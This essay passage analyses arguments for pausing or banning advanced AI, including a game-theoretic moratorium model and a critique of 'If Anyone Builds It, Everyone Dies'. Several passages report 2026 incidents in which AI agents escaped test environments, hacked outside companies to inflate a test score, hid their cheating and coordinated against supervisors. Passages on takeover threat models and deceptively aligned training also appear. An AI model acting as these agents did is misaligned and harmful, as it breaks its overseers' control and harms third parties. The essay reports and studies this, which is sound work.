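This argument is valid, and if it is also sound, a pause fails the efficacy test whatever its other side effects. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the countries that paused, the least cautious researchers to leave for countries that didn't, and legal companies to exploit loopholes. Better hardware would cause the sudden jump. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would be sixteen times as high after a ten-year pause on training. Companies could then build much more powerful models at once, without the gradual steps that let people find and correct mistakes.

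Most of these effects depend on some countries continuing development, so they count against a national pause much more than a worldwide one. Belrose objected separately to a worldwide pause, arguing that most such treaties fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. Manheim replied that treaties often do some good without fully succeeding, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. He cited the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, thought the spread of nuclear weapons to many countries showed that a pause was impossible. Manheim answered that more countries would have built them without international cooperation, although he later accepted that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

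Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. Governments have made supposedly temporary bans permanent, and have regulated nuclear power so strictly that companies in some places built hardly any new plants for decades. Barnett thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing all the accumulated hardware at once, or need ever harsher enforcement. *Pause For Thought* called world dictatorship a silly thing to fear, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them. But it admitted that people a hundred years ago would not have believed California could more or less ban new houses without a police state.

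The participants also disagreed about how much safety researchers still had to achieve. Belrose took it as a good sign that developers could train language models to refuse offensive requests. Steven Byrnes and others objected that such training might only produce AI that says nice things to the people who have power over it while keeping other goals. If they were right, the models' good behaviour in 2023 was weak evidence that safety researchers could succeed without extra time.

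Belrose's point about research was stronger in 2023 than it is now. She feared that a pause would leave researchers studying GPT-4, then the leading model. Models in 2026 can break into other companies' computers, so researchers would have plenty of dangerous behaviour to study during a pause today. Her point about hardware is as strong as it was, but it applies mainly to pauses that end abruptly. A supporter of a pause can propose ending it gradually, but then has to argue that politicians under pressure from foreign competition would stick to that plan.

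Even if all these objections were answered, the premise about alternatives would still need defending. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, legislators from several American states have asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties would verify. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of leading companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. An alternative counts against a pause only if governments can't pursue both, or if the alternative would make a pause unnecessary. The tools in the letter meet neither condition, because a worldwide pause would need them.

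### What the pauses of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued with smaller ones. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

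OpenAI soon paused again after an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in the company's network filters on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped the agent's training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. By 23 October it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

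Because these pauses happened, they refute the claim that competition makes every voluntary pause impossible. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security work, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. But a short pause doesn't show that a longer one is possible. Most campaigners want a pause that lasts much longer, covers every leading developer and lets outsiders verify compliance. OpenAI's pauses had none of these features. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted at the time that neither company was stopping, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

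The pauses are also weak evidence about whether pausing works. OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its test environments, and an agent still reached the internet in September. This shows that a pause gives people time but doesn't guarantee that they find the right gaps. The pause may still have helped, since there might have been more escapes without the extra work.

Moving to a particular policy also raises the question of who should act. In June, OpenAI said that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should make the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). In September, President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China (Condon (2026)). The feasibility premise is about what governments *can* do, so Trump's refusal doesn't make it false. A better reason to doubt it is Anthropic's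 warning that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

### A game between two states

Trump's remark reflects a common objection to a moratorium, that each country does better by racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a mathematical model. Leonard Dung, who wrote the five-premise argument for disempowerment, is a co-author.

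In the model, two states each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and can be anything from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. A winner that raced loses control 15 per cent of the time, and a winner that paused never does. If s is a state's own chance of keeping control and r is its rival's, its expected payoff is

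P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Racing makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. In one case that Roussel and colleagues examine, there is little uncertainty and the loser gets nothing (W = 1). A state that races against an equally capable but pausing rival then wins about 82 per cent of the time. The table shows what a state can expect in this case, calculated with the formula.

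| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is above about 1.6, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses, so a moratorium is stable once both have joined. But until C reaches about 8.9, a state still does better to race if its rival races, and two states that would both prefer a moratorium may keep racing because neither trusts the other.

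These limits depend on the assumptions. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the measure of uncertainty is doubled, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. For example, if the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, this happens when C is 2.5.

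Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium is not *necessarily* against a state's interests, and their model supports that. It doesn't show that a moratorium is in any actual state's interests now, which would require an estimate of C. They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but a country can found an institute and still care more about beating its rival, as Trump's remark suggests.

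The model also makes a moratorium look easier than it would be. When both states pause, one of them still wins and builds superintelligence without any risk, so "pause" here means something closer to careful development than to a ban. A state that expected a moratorium to keep superintelligence from everyone for fifty years would have to compare racing with life as it is now, an outcome the model leaves out. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that there are only two states, each chooses only once, and neither can carry on more cautiously instead of stopping. They also note that a moratorium could be in every state's interest and still fail because nobody could verify it.

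### If the others won't stop

Even if every AI company ought to stop, it doesn't follow that a single company ought to stop when the others won't, or that it may as well race.

In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declined, the editor would find a less expert reviewer who would write it. Jackson and Pargetter ask whether he ought to accept.

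*Possibilists* say that he should accept, because the best course open to him is to accept and write, and accepting is part of it. *Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that he should decline, because what matters is what would actually happen if he accepted. Actualists can agree that he ought to accept and write, but they deny that he therefore ought to accept. In their view, "he ought to do A and B, so he ought to do A" is invalid.

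Each position has an awkward consequence. Under possibilism, Procrastinate ought to do something that will predictably leave the editor without a review. Under actualism, people can escape a duty because of their own faults. A company, for example, might say it has no duty to pause because it would only waste the time.

The dispute matters for a country that is thinking of pausing on its own. Suppose the best thing it could do is pause, spend the time on safety research and then lift the pause gradually. A possibilist would conclude that it ought to pause. An actualist would first ask whether its politicians would fund the research and resist pressure to lift the pause quickly. Belrose's argument is actualist because she judges a pause by what governments would probably do with it.

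A company that plans to race to the front and slow down once its models become dangerous raises the same issue. If this plan is the best one available, a possibilist will tell the company to race, while an actualist will want evidence that it would later slow down. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that a company would slow down for a few weeks.

But Procrastinate's problem is his own future conduct, which is up to him. What rival companies do is not up to a single company, so "everyone stops" is not among its options. Possibilists and actualists can therefore agree that it should take its rivals' behaviour as given, except where it can influence them. A joint duty to stop doesn't determine what one company ought to do alone.

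It also doesn't follow that the company ought to race. Suppose a careful company has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and its reckless rival has a 25 per cent chance. If the careful company stops, the rival will certainly be first, so the risk is 25 per cent. If it carries on and each is equally likely to be first, the risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the competition makes both companies less careful, so that their risks rise to 20 and 40 per cent, the risk is 30 per cent and the careful company would have done better to stop. It could also keep working at a slower pace, or stay just behind the leader and press for regulation.

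The choice also depends on what the company or country cares about. In the moratorium game, if only one of two equal states pauses, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the cautious state still sometimes wins. A state that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would therefore pause even if its rival raced. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose a deadly risk on people without their consent may say that a company ought to stop even if this changes nothing, just as a man ought not to join a lynch mob that will succeed without him.

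Anthropic says that a pause by one company would mainly change which company is ahead, but that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a conditional statement helps only if someone can bring about the condition. If every company promised to stop once the others had stopped, they could all keep racing without breaking their promises.

### A climb to Armageddon

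People on both sides of the pause debate usually take for granted that safety work reduces risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that it may do the opposite. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her to fall from higher up, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI is roughly this:

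1. *Certain failure.* AI will suffer a safety failure.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. *Common decency.* People ought not to do something if they expect things to go worse as a result.
5. Therefore, people ought not to provide safety measures for AI. (From 1, 2, 3 and 4)

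A failure of AI here means an event directly responsible for at least ten thousand deaths. The argument is valid and depends mainly on line 2. Lines 2, 3 and 4 entail the conclusion without line 1, but line 2 is hard to believe unless failure is certain. Suppose that without safety measures, AI will certainly fail early and kill 10,000 people. With safety measures, a failure would kill a million people, but the chance of one ever happening is only 0.5 per cent. The measures would then make the first failure worse if it happened, but they would reduce the expected deaths from 10,000 to 5,000.

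Optimists can therefore reject line 1 and say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because fallible people have to write the rules, program the safeguards and switch off the power. They add that safety has to be precise, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, while almost any misuse of great power does damage. These are good reasons to expect that safety will never be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent this year and halved each year after, the chance of ever failing would be below 2 per cent. An optimist would still have to explain how fallible people could keep improving safety at that rate.

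Others accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing damage is harder than preventing it, and that measures meant to limit damage may also delay failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures both delay failure and limit damage effectively. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so a fall from higher up might hurt her less. For measures like that, line 2 may be false.

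Another reply is that the first failure isn't the only one that matters. In an example from the paper, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, because that attack is now on the town, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues treat this kind of reply as a challenge to line 3. But the reply accepts line 3, and the example refutes line 2, because the outcome with the worse first attack is the better one.

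They answer that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable, and that a small early disaster might make a larger one less likely by prompting people to take more care. Accidents can have this effect. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but it led OpenAI to pause some of its training and strengthen its security. But taking more care usually means adopting safety measures, which people should not provide according to the argument. If those measures would help after the accident, defenders of the argument have to explain why the same measures wouldn't help before it.

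The argument compares only two options, giving the climber chalk and leaving her to climb without it. Someone standing four feet below her could also tell her to come down. Likewise, the early disaster might persuade people to stop building more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

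## A full example: from "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" to a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Their argument starts with claims about AI and ends with a proposed treaty, so a reader can apply the whole procedure to it.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's description of a superintelligence as an AI "smarter than humanity collectively". Their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is short for the claim that if anyone builds such an AI with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The treaty they propose would stop all research that could lead to a superintelligence and let governments monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips.

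### The argument in standard form

In the version below, aligning an AI means giving it goals compatible with human survival. "The ban" is a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence that lasts until people know how to align it. Labels show which step each premise belongs to and whether the authors state it.

1. *(Risk, stated)* If AI development continues as it is now, someone will build a superintelligence.
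2. *(Risk, stated)* If AI development continues as it is now, nobody will know how to align a superintelligence before someone builds one.
3. *(Risk, stated)* If someone builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align one, it will have goals that conflict with human survival.
4. *(Risk, stated)* If a superintelligence has such goals, it will defeat humanity and everyone will die.
5. If AI development continues as it is now, everyone will die. (From 1, 2, 3 and 4)
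6. *(Value, stated)* The death of everyone would be worse than any harm short of a comparable catastrophe.
7. *(Policy, unstated)* All the harm that the ban would do falls short of a comparable catastrophe.
8. If AI development continues as it is now, the result will be worse than all the harm that the ban would do. (From 5, 6 and 7)
9. *(Policy, stated)* Governments can impose the ban and keep it in force.
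10. *(Policy, stated)* The ban would prevent that result.
11. *(Policy, stated)* No less harmful measure would prevent it.
12. *(Policy, stated)* If governments put off the ban, it may come too late.
13. *(Principle, unstated)* If continuing as now will have a result worse than all the harm that a measure would do, governments can take the measure, it would prevent the result, no less harmful measure would, and delay may make it come too late, then governments ought to take the measure now.
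14. Therefore, governments ought to impose the ban now. (From 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13)

The argument is valid. If development continues as it is now, lines 1 and 2 imply that someone will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align one. It will then have harmful goals (line 3), and everyone will die (line 4). Lines 8 to 12 then supply every condition in line 13.

The title claim covers only lines 3 and 4. Someone could accept it and still see no need for a ban if they expect that nobody will manage to build a superintelligence, or that researchers will learn to align one first.

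### The four premises about risk

**Someone will build a superintelligence.** *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that some companies openly plan to build one and expect to profit from it, that AI could take over AI research and speed it up, and that no law of physics prevents machines from surpassing biological minds. The book doesn't say when this will happen. Kraus hardly disputes this premise. Another reviewer, writing on an online forum, gives a 10 per cent chance that nobody will build superintelligent agents, because investment might collapse, the technology might stall at chatbots, or governments might ban it.

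Evidence from 2026 suggests that the feedback *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicted has begun. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research (reported in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). The feedback could still run out before anyone reaches superintelligence.

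**Nobody will know how to align it in time.** Engineers make a modern AI model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read the model's behaviour from those numbers. Researchers can test alignment methods on weak models, but Yudkowsky and Soares think those methods may fail on the first model strong enough to kill everyone, and that nobody will get a second try. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, whose defects often appear only once it is out of reach.

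Kraus replies that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* never makes clear why we should expect such a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of models could help researchers align the next. The book's answer is that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus considers the second claim rather bold, and it is, since people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves.

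In 2026, AI agents escaped from their developers' control without killing anyone, which is the kind of warning that gradual learning requires. But according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped in July. Another of its agents reached the internet in September, after the company had strengthened its test environments. These cases give researchers chances to learn, but they don't suggest that researchers are learning fast enough.

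Kraus also complains that the book assumes society will fail to notice or respond to the danger. Its fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as soon as its training ends. Yet Sable's makers do no real safety testing, no government has meaningful rules, and nobody suspects AI when Sable starts a plague. By late 2026, people were more alert than the characters in the story. Companies had admitted the escapes and paused some training, and members of Congress had cited the escapes in calling for new laws. But Congress had not passed a ban, so the story may be more realistic about laws than about public alarm.

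**Its goals will conflict with human survival.** *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, possibly strange ones. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but people ended up craving ice cream. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might produce a different goal that happens to match helpfulness during training.

Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas developers can stop training, test the model and change the process. The forum reviewer gives a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training will produce no catastrophic misalignment, partly because models' written reasoning looks friendly and contains no serious plans for a takeover.

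That last observation is less comforting than it was. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. They tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. So AI systems can knowingly break rules to reach a goal. But their goal was to complete an assignment that people had given them, which is very different from a goal that conflicts with human survival.

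**It will defeat humanity.** A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use undiscovered science. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a war against it to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies and biological laboratories could improve their security, cheap AI models could watch the powerful ones, and inventing new weapons might take longer than the book suggests. Billions of other AI agents might also resist a takeover.

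Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the other agents might join in. One message investigators found after the July escape, "We should obey collective", is some evidence for this, because it shows agents cooperating against their supervisors' instructions. But the agents didn't come close to defeating humanity. No one can test line 4 directly before a superintelligence exists, and even strong evidence that such an AI would be formidable leaves some doubt about whether it would win.

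The forum reviewer combines these doubts in a calculation. Each figure is the chance that something prevents disaster, given that the others have failed.

| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% |
| Researchers find a better way to align them | 70% |
| People shut the danger down after a near miss | 60% |
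| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 per cent. Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. If that could happen only if all four premises about risk were true, the premises would need an average probability of almost 99.9 per cent.

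The reviewer's total of 2.6 per cent is too low to use when deciding whether to ban the technology. It includes a 60 per cent chance that people will respond to a near miss, and the reviewer elsewhere describes this response as a ban. Someone who opposes a ban because the risk is only 2.6 per cent may therefore be relying on a later ban to keep it that low. Without the near-miss row, the reviewer's figures give about 6.5 per cent.

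### Near certainty and a 10 per cent chance

If everyone will almost certainly die, a weak value claim is enough for the argument. People who care only about those alive now and people who care about the distant future can both accept line 6. The benefits of superintelligence hardly count against the ban, since nobody would survive to enjoy them. The principle of action is also easy to accept, because maximising expected value, avoiding the worst case and refusing to gamble with other people's lives would all favour a ban that worked and did tolerable harm.

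If the chance that everyone will die is 10 per cent, the most likely result of continuing is that people survive and get the benefits. Line 5 becomes "there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die", and line 8 no longer follows. To repair the argument, a supporter of the ban has to claim that a 10 per cent chance of everyone's death is worse than all the harm of the ban, including cures that arrive decades late. Line 13 also has to become a principle about risks rather than guaranteed results.

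Suppose that the principle is to maximise expected value, that the risk is 10 per cent, and that the ban would remove all of it. The ban is then worthwhile if it reduces the value of a good future by less than 10 per cent. If only people alive now count, 0.75 per cent of them die each year, and a successful superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, the ban can last about 13 years. Yudkowsky and Soares think that eighty years might be enough to solve the problem, but most people alive today would be dead by then. On these assumptions, someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept such a long ban, but someone who counts only existing people could not.

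Gyges's *Against Doom & Pause AI* quotes Bostrom's retort that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". In the book, "everyone dies" means that humanity ends, while in the retort it means that each person dies of old age or illness and other people take their place. The retort has force against someone who cares only about people alive now, and much less against someone who wants humanity to continue.

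Some supporters of a ban say that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, call that chance "unacceptable" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that governments strictly regulate dangers, such as those in the nuclear industry, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

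This comparison is a good reason for strict rules, but regulators do license nuclear reactors that meet their standards. Scher and colleagues could reply that nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would meet any such standard, so a licensing system would have to refuse every application. Strict licensing and a temporary ban might therefore have the same effect on superintelligence but very different effects on weaker AI.

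### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers who build dangerous machines often write a safety case, which sets out what they claim about the machine, their argument and their evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, sketch the book's argument in this form. Their top claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using current techniques, it causes a catastrophe for civilisation. They divide it into four sub-claims, all of which must be true:

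- *Reachable.* Current techniques can produce a superintelligence.
- *Unaligned.* Its goals will not protect human survival.
- *Overpowers.* It will escape containment and gain a decisive advantage over humanity.
- *Irreversible.* The first lethal failure will be final, and nobody will get a usable warning.

Barrett and colleagues' evidence for the first sub-claim includes test scores that rise from one generation of models to the next. Their evidence for the second includes experiments in which trained agents pursued the wrong goal once their surroundings changed. They note that those agents were narrow systems and that researchers dispute whether the results carry over to language models.

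A *defeater* is a reason that, if correct, would undo a claim or a step in the argument. If a witness says she saw the butler in the garden, the fact that she wasn't wearing her glasses is a defeater. It removes a reason for thinking he was in the garden, though it doesn't show that he was indoors. People who write safety cases are supposed to look for defeaters themselves, then answer them or change the case.

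For example, Barrett and colleagues accept that AI's abilities have grown with computing power and data, but list as a possible defeater that the trend may not continue all the way to superintelligence. They are less careful with the idea that people should model AI trained by reinforcement learning as seeking power. They accept this as true enough to be useful and list no defeater, although Thorstad's objections to arguments for power-seeking are an obvious candidate.

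The book's central claim can also act as a defeater for a company's claim that its future AI will be safe enough. The book gives reasons to doubt the company's claim, and the company has to answer them. This use of the argument requires proving much less, just as an inspector who finds that nobody has tested a bridge can refuse to open it without showing that it will collapse.

Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could fully dismiss every significant defeater to the book's argument. They think reviewers can judge only the quality of the reasoning and can't check it against experience, because a superintelligence would have no real predecessors. That is hard to reconcile with 99.5 per cent confidence, but it doesn't justify confidence that AI is safe.

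Barrett and colleagues also separate the claim that building a superintelligence causes catastrophe from the broader claim that a government would have to accept, which is that the nation should shut down its whole system for developing frontier AI now, through an international treaty, to avoid catastrophe. The broader claim also requires that a treaty is the best way to avert the disaster and that governments must enact it now. They say the book argues for these two sub-claims far less fully. This is surprising, because evidence about treaties is easier to find than evidence about superintelligence. Governments have decades of experience with agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

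### The premises about the ban

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim that governments can impose the ban. They argue that any country whose leaders understood the danger would want to join, because the leaders would fear for their own lives. They accept that a reckless country might go ahead if it believed superintelligence had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think the true odds are nothing like that.

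The book's case for line 9 therefore depends on how high the risk is and on whether leaders believe it. Someone who lowers the risk claim to 10 per cent can't keep the rest of the argument unchanged, because the main reason for expecting countries to comply becomes much weaker. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Leaders can change their minds, but Trump clearly didn't expect superintelligence to kill whoever built it first.

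Enforcement creates a problem for line 7, the premise that the ban wouldn't cause a comparable catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that countries may have to use military force against one that insists on building a superintelligence, and that saving the human race would justify even a war. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and an attack on the data centres of a country that has them could start a nuclear war. Even a terrible war might be the lesser evil if everyone would otherwise die, but if the risk from AI is 10 per cent, the chance of such a war could outweigh the benefit of the ban.

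The ban would also have to cover nearly everyone, since partial compliance might only change who builds a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

The claim that nothing less would work depends heavily on the premises about alignment. If nobody can align a superintelligence, audits and licences can only delay the disaster, unless they amount to a ban. Kraus thinks less drastic measures could be valuable if alignment is merely difficult. Barrett and colleagues add that the book's choice of question leaves out steps a country could take alone and new training methods that might produce safer AI. A supporter of line 11 has to show that these would not be enough.

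As for timing, the authors' draft treaty says that countries must stop work leading towards superintelligence because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Barrett and colleagues observe that a country could sign and later withdraw, or refuse and sign later. Signing later is an option only until someone builds a superintelligence, which favours acting early. But governments could also try to reduce the uncertainty. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would have a federal standards agency track how far AI is improving itself. Monitoring alone would not stop the work, so a supporter of waiting would need to show that monitoring would give enough warning and that governments would act on the warning.

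### What three proposed bans would prohibit

Three documents from 2025 and 2026 propose bans on superintelligence. According to the *Superintelligence ban* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, with signatories including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released the text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026.

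| Source | What it would ban | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 14 | Developing superintelligence, worldwide | People know how to align one |
| The Statement | Developing superintelligence | At least until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| The draft agreement | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence, worldwide | People can develop superintelligence safely, possibly decades later |
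| The Act | Superintelligence and systems with any of six "precursor" traits, in the United States | Permanently for superintelligence |
| The Act's pause | Developing the most advanced AI, in the United States | A new federal department issues safety rules |

The Statement comes closest to the book's conclusion, but its demand for public support doesn't follow from the book's premises. If researchers learned to align a superintelligence and the public still didn't want one, the Statement would still call for a ban, but lines 1 to 14 would no longer support it. Defending the ban in that case requires a further premise, for example that nobody may transform everyone's life without their agreement. The Statement also doesn't specify how a ban would work, which makes it easy to cite for other purposes. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary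 of another bill, quotes it in support of a halt to building AI data centres, a measure that the Statement doesn't mention.

The draft agreement is much more exact. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI models.

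The upper limit is below the size of some past training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Neither is a superintelligence, so the book's premises don't by themselves support banning new models of that size. Scher and colleagues add the missing premise that a safe limit has to be well below the size at which runs produce dangerous abilities, because nobody knows what that size is and better methods keep increasing what a run of a given size can achieve. This is reasonable, but it makes the ban more harmful, because people would also lose the benefits of models that would have been safe. That makes it harder to defend line 7 and the claim that no less harmful measure would work.

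The Act differs from the ban that the premises support in two ways. First, its ban on superintelligence is permanent, while the book's argument supports a ban only until people know how to align a superintelligence. A permanent ban needs another premise, perhaps that people should never hand over so much power even to a friendly machine. Second, the Act would bind only the United States, although it would direct the government to seek international agreements. Premises about a worldwide ban don't show that a national one would work. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry made this objection to the bill's pause.

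The word "superintelligence" also changes meaning. In the book it means an AI smarter than all of humanity together. In their first summary of the Act, Sanders and Casar applied it to any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later bill, as Cappelletti describes it, covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An AI could be better than any individual at most tasks and still be unable to overpower humanity. Using the book's argument to support a ban on such an AI would be an equivocation, unless someone added a premise connecting the two meanings.

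The clause on precursors is broader still. According to Reason, it covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the Act would outlaw systems that leading companies are developing now, which seems right if the sponsors' description is accurate. Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans as another of the characteristics, and the agents that hid their cheating in July apparently had it.

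The sponsors could support this clause with a different argument. AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have already escaped control and broken into other companies' systems, so perhaps governments should stop companies from developing such agents until those companies can contain them. This argument assumes nothing about superintelligence, but it needs evidence that better containment would not be enough, and it supports a temporary halt better than a permanent ban.

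Opponents can also blur what the Act would prohibit. The think tank ITIF (2026) responded to the Act's announcement by warning that "banning advances in artificial intelligence" would sacrifice lower costs for families and medical breakthroughs. This is a fair objection to the pause and the clause on precursors, but as an objection to banning only superintelligence, it needs the premise that weaker AI couldn't provide most of those benefits.

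### Rejecting or accepting the ban too quickly

Gyges considers the two-line argument that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and that the only rational response is therefore to ban it completely for a long time or forever. Gyges thinks AI is roughly as dangerous as other sciences, or somewhat more so, and therefore rejects both the first line and the conclusion.

That step is invalid. If a theatre is on fire, the audience should leave, but the absence of a fire doesn't show that they should stay, because there might be a gas leak. A ban might likewise be justified by a 10 per cent risk of extinction, or by other dangers. Scher and colleagues say that a halt would also help to prevent mass unemployment, misuse of AI and conflict between states, so people could support it without worrying about misaligned AI. Refuting the book doesn't settle whether those dangers justify a ban.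 Gyges also argues that campaigning for a ban could get in the way of better measures, such as safety evaluations, and supporters of a ban would have to answer that objection separately.

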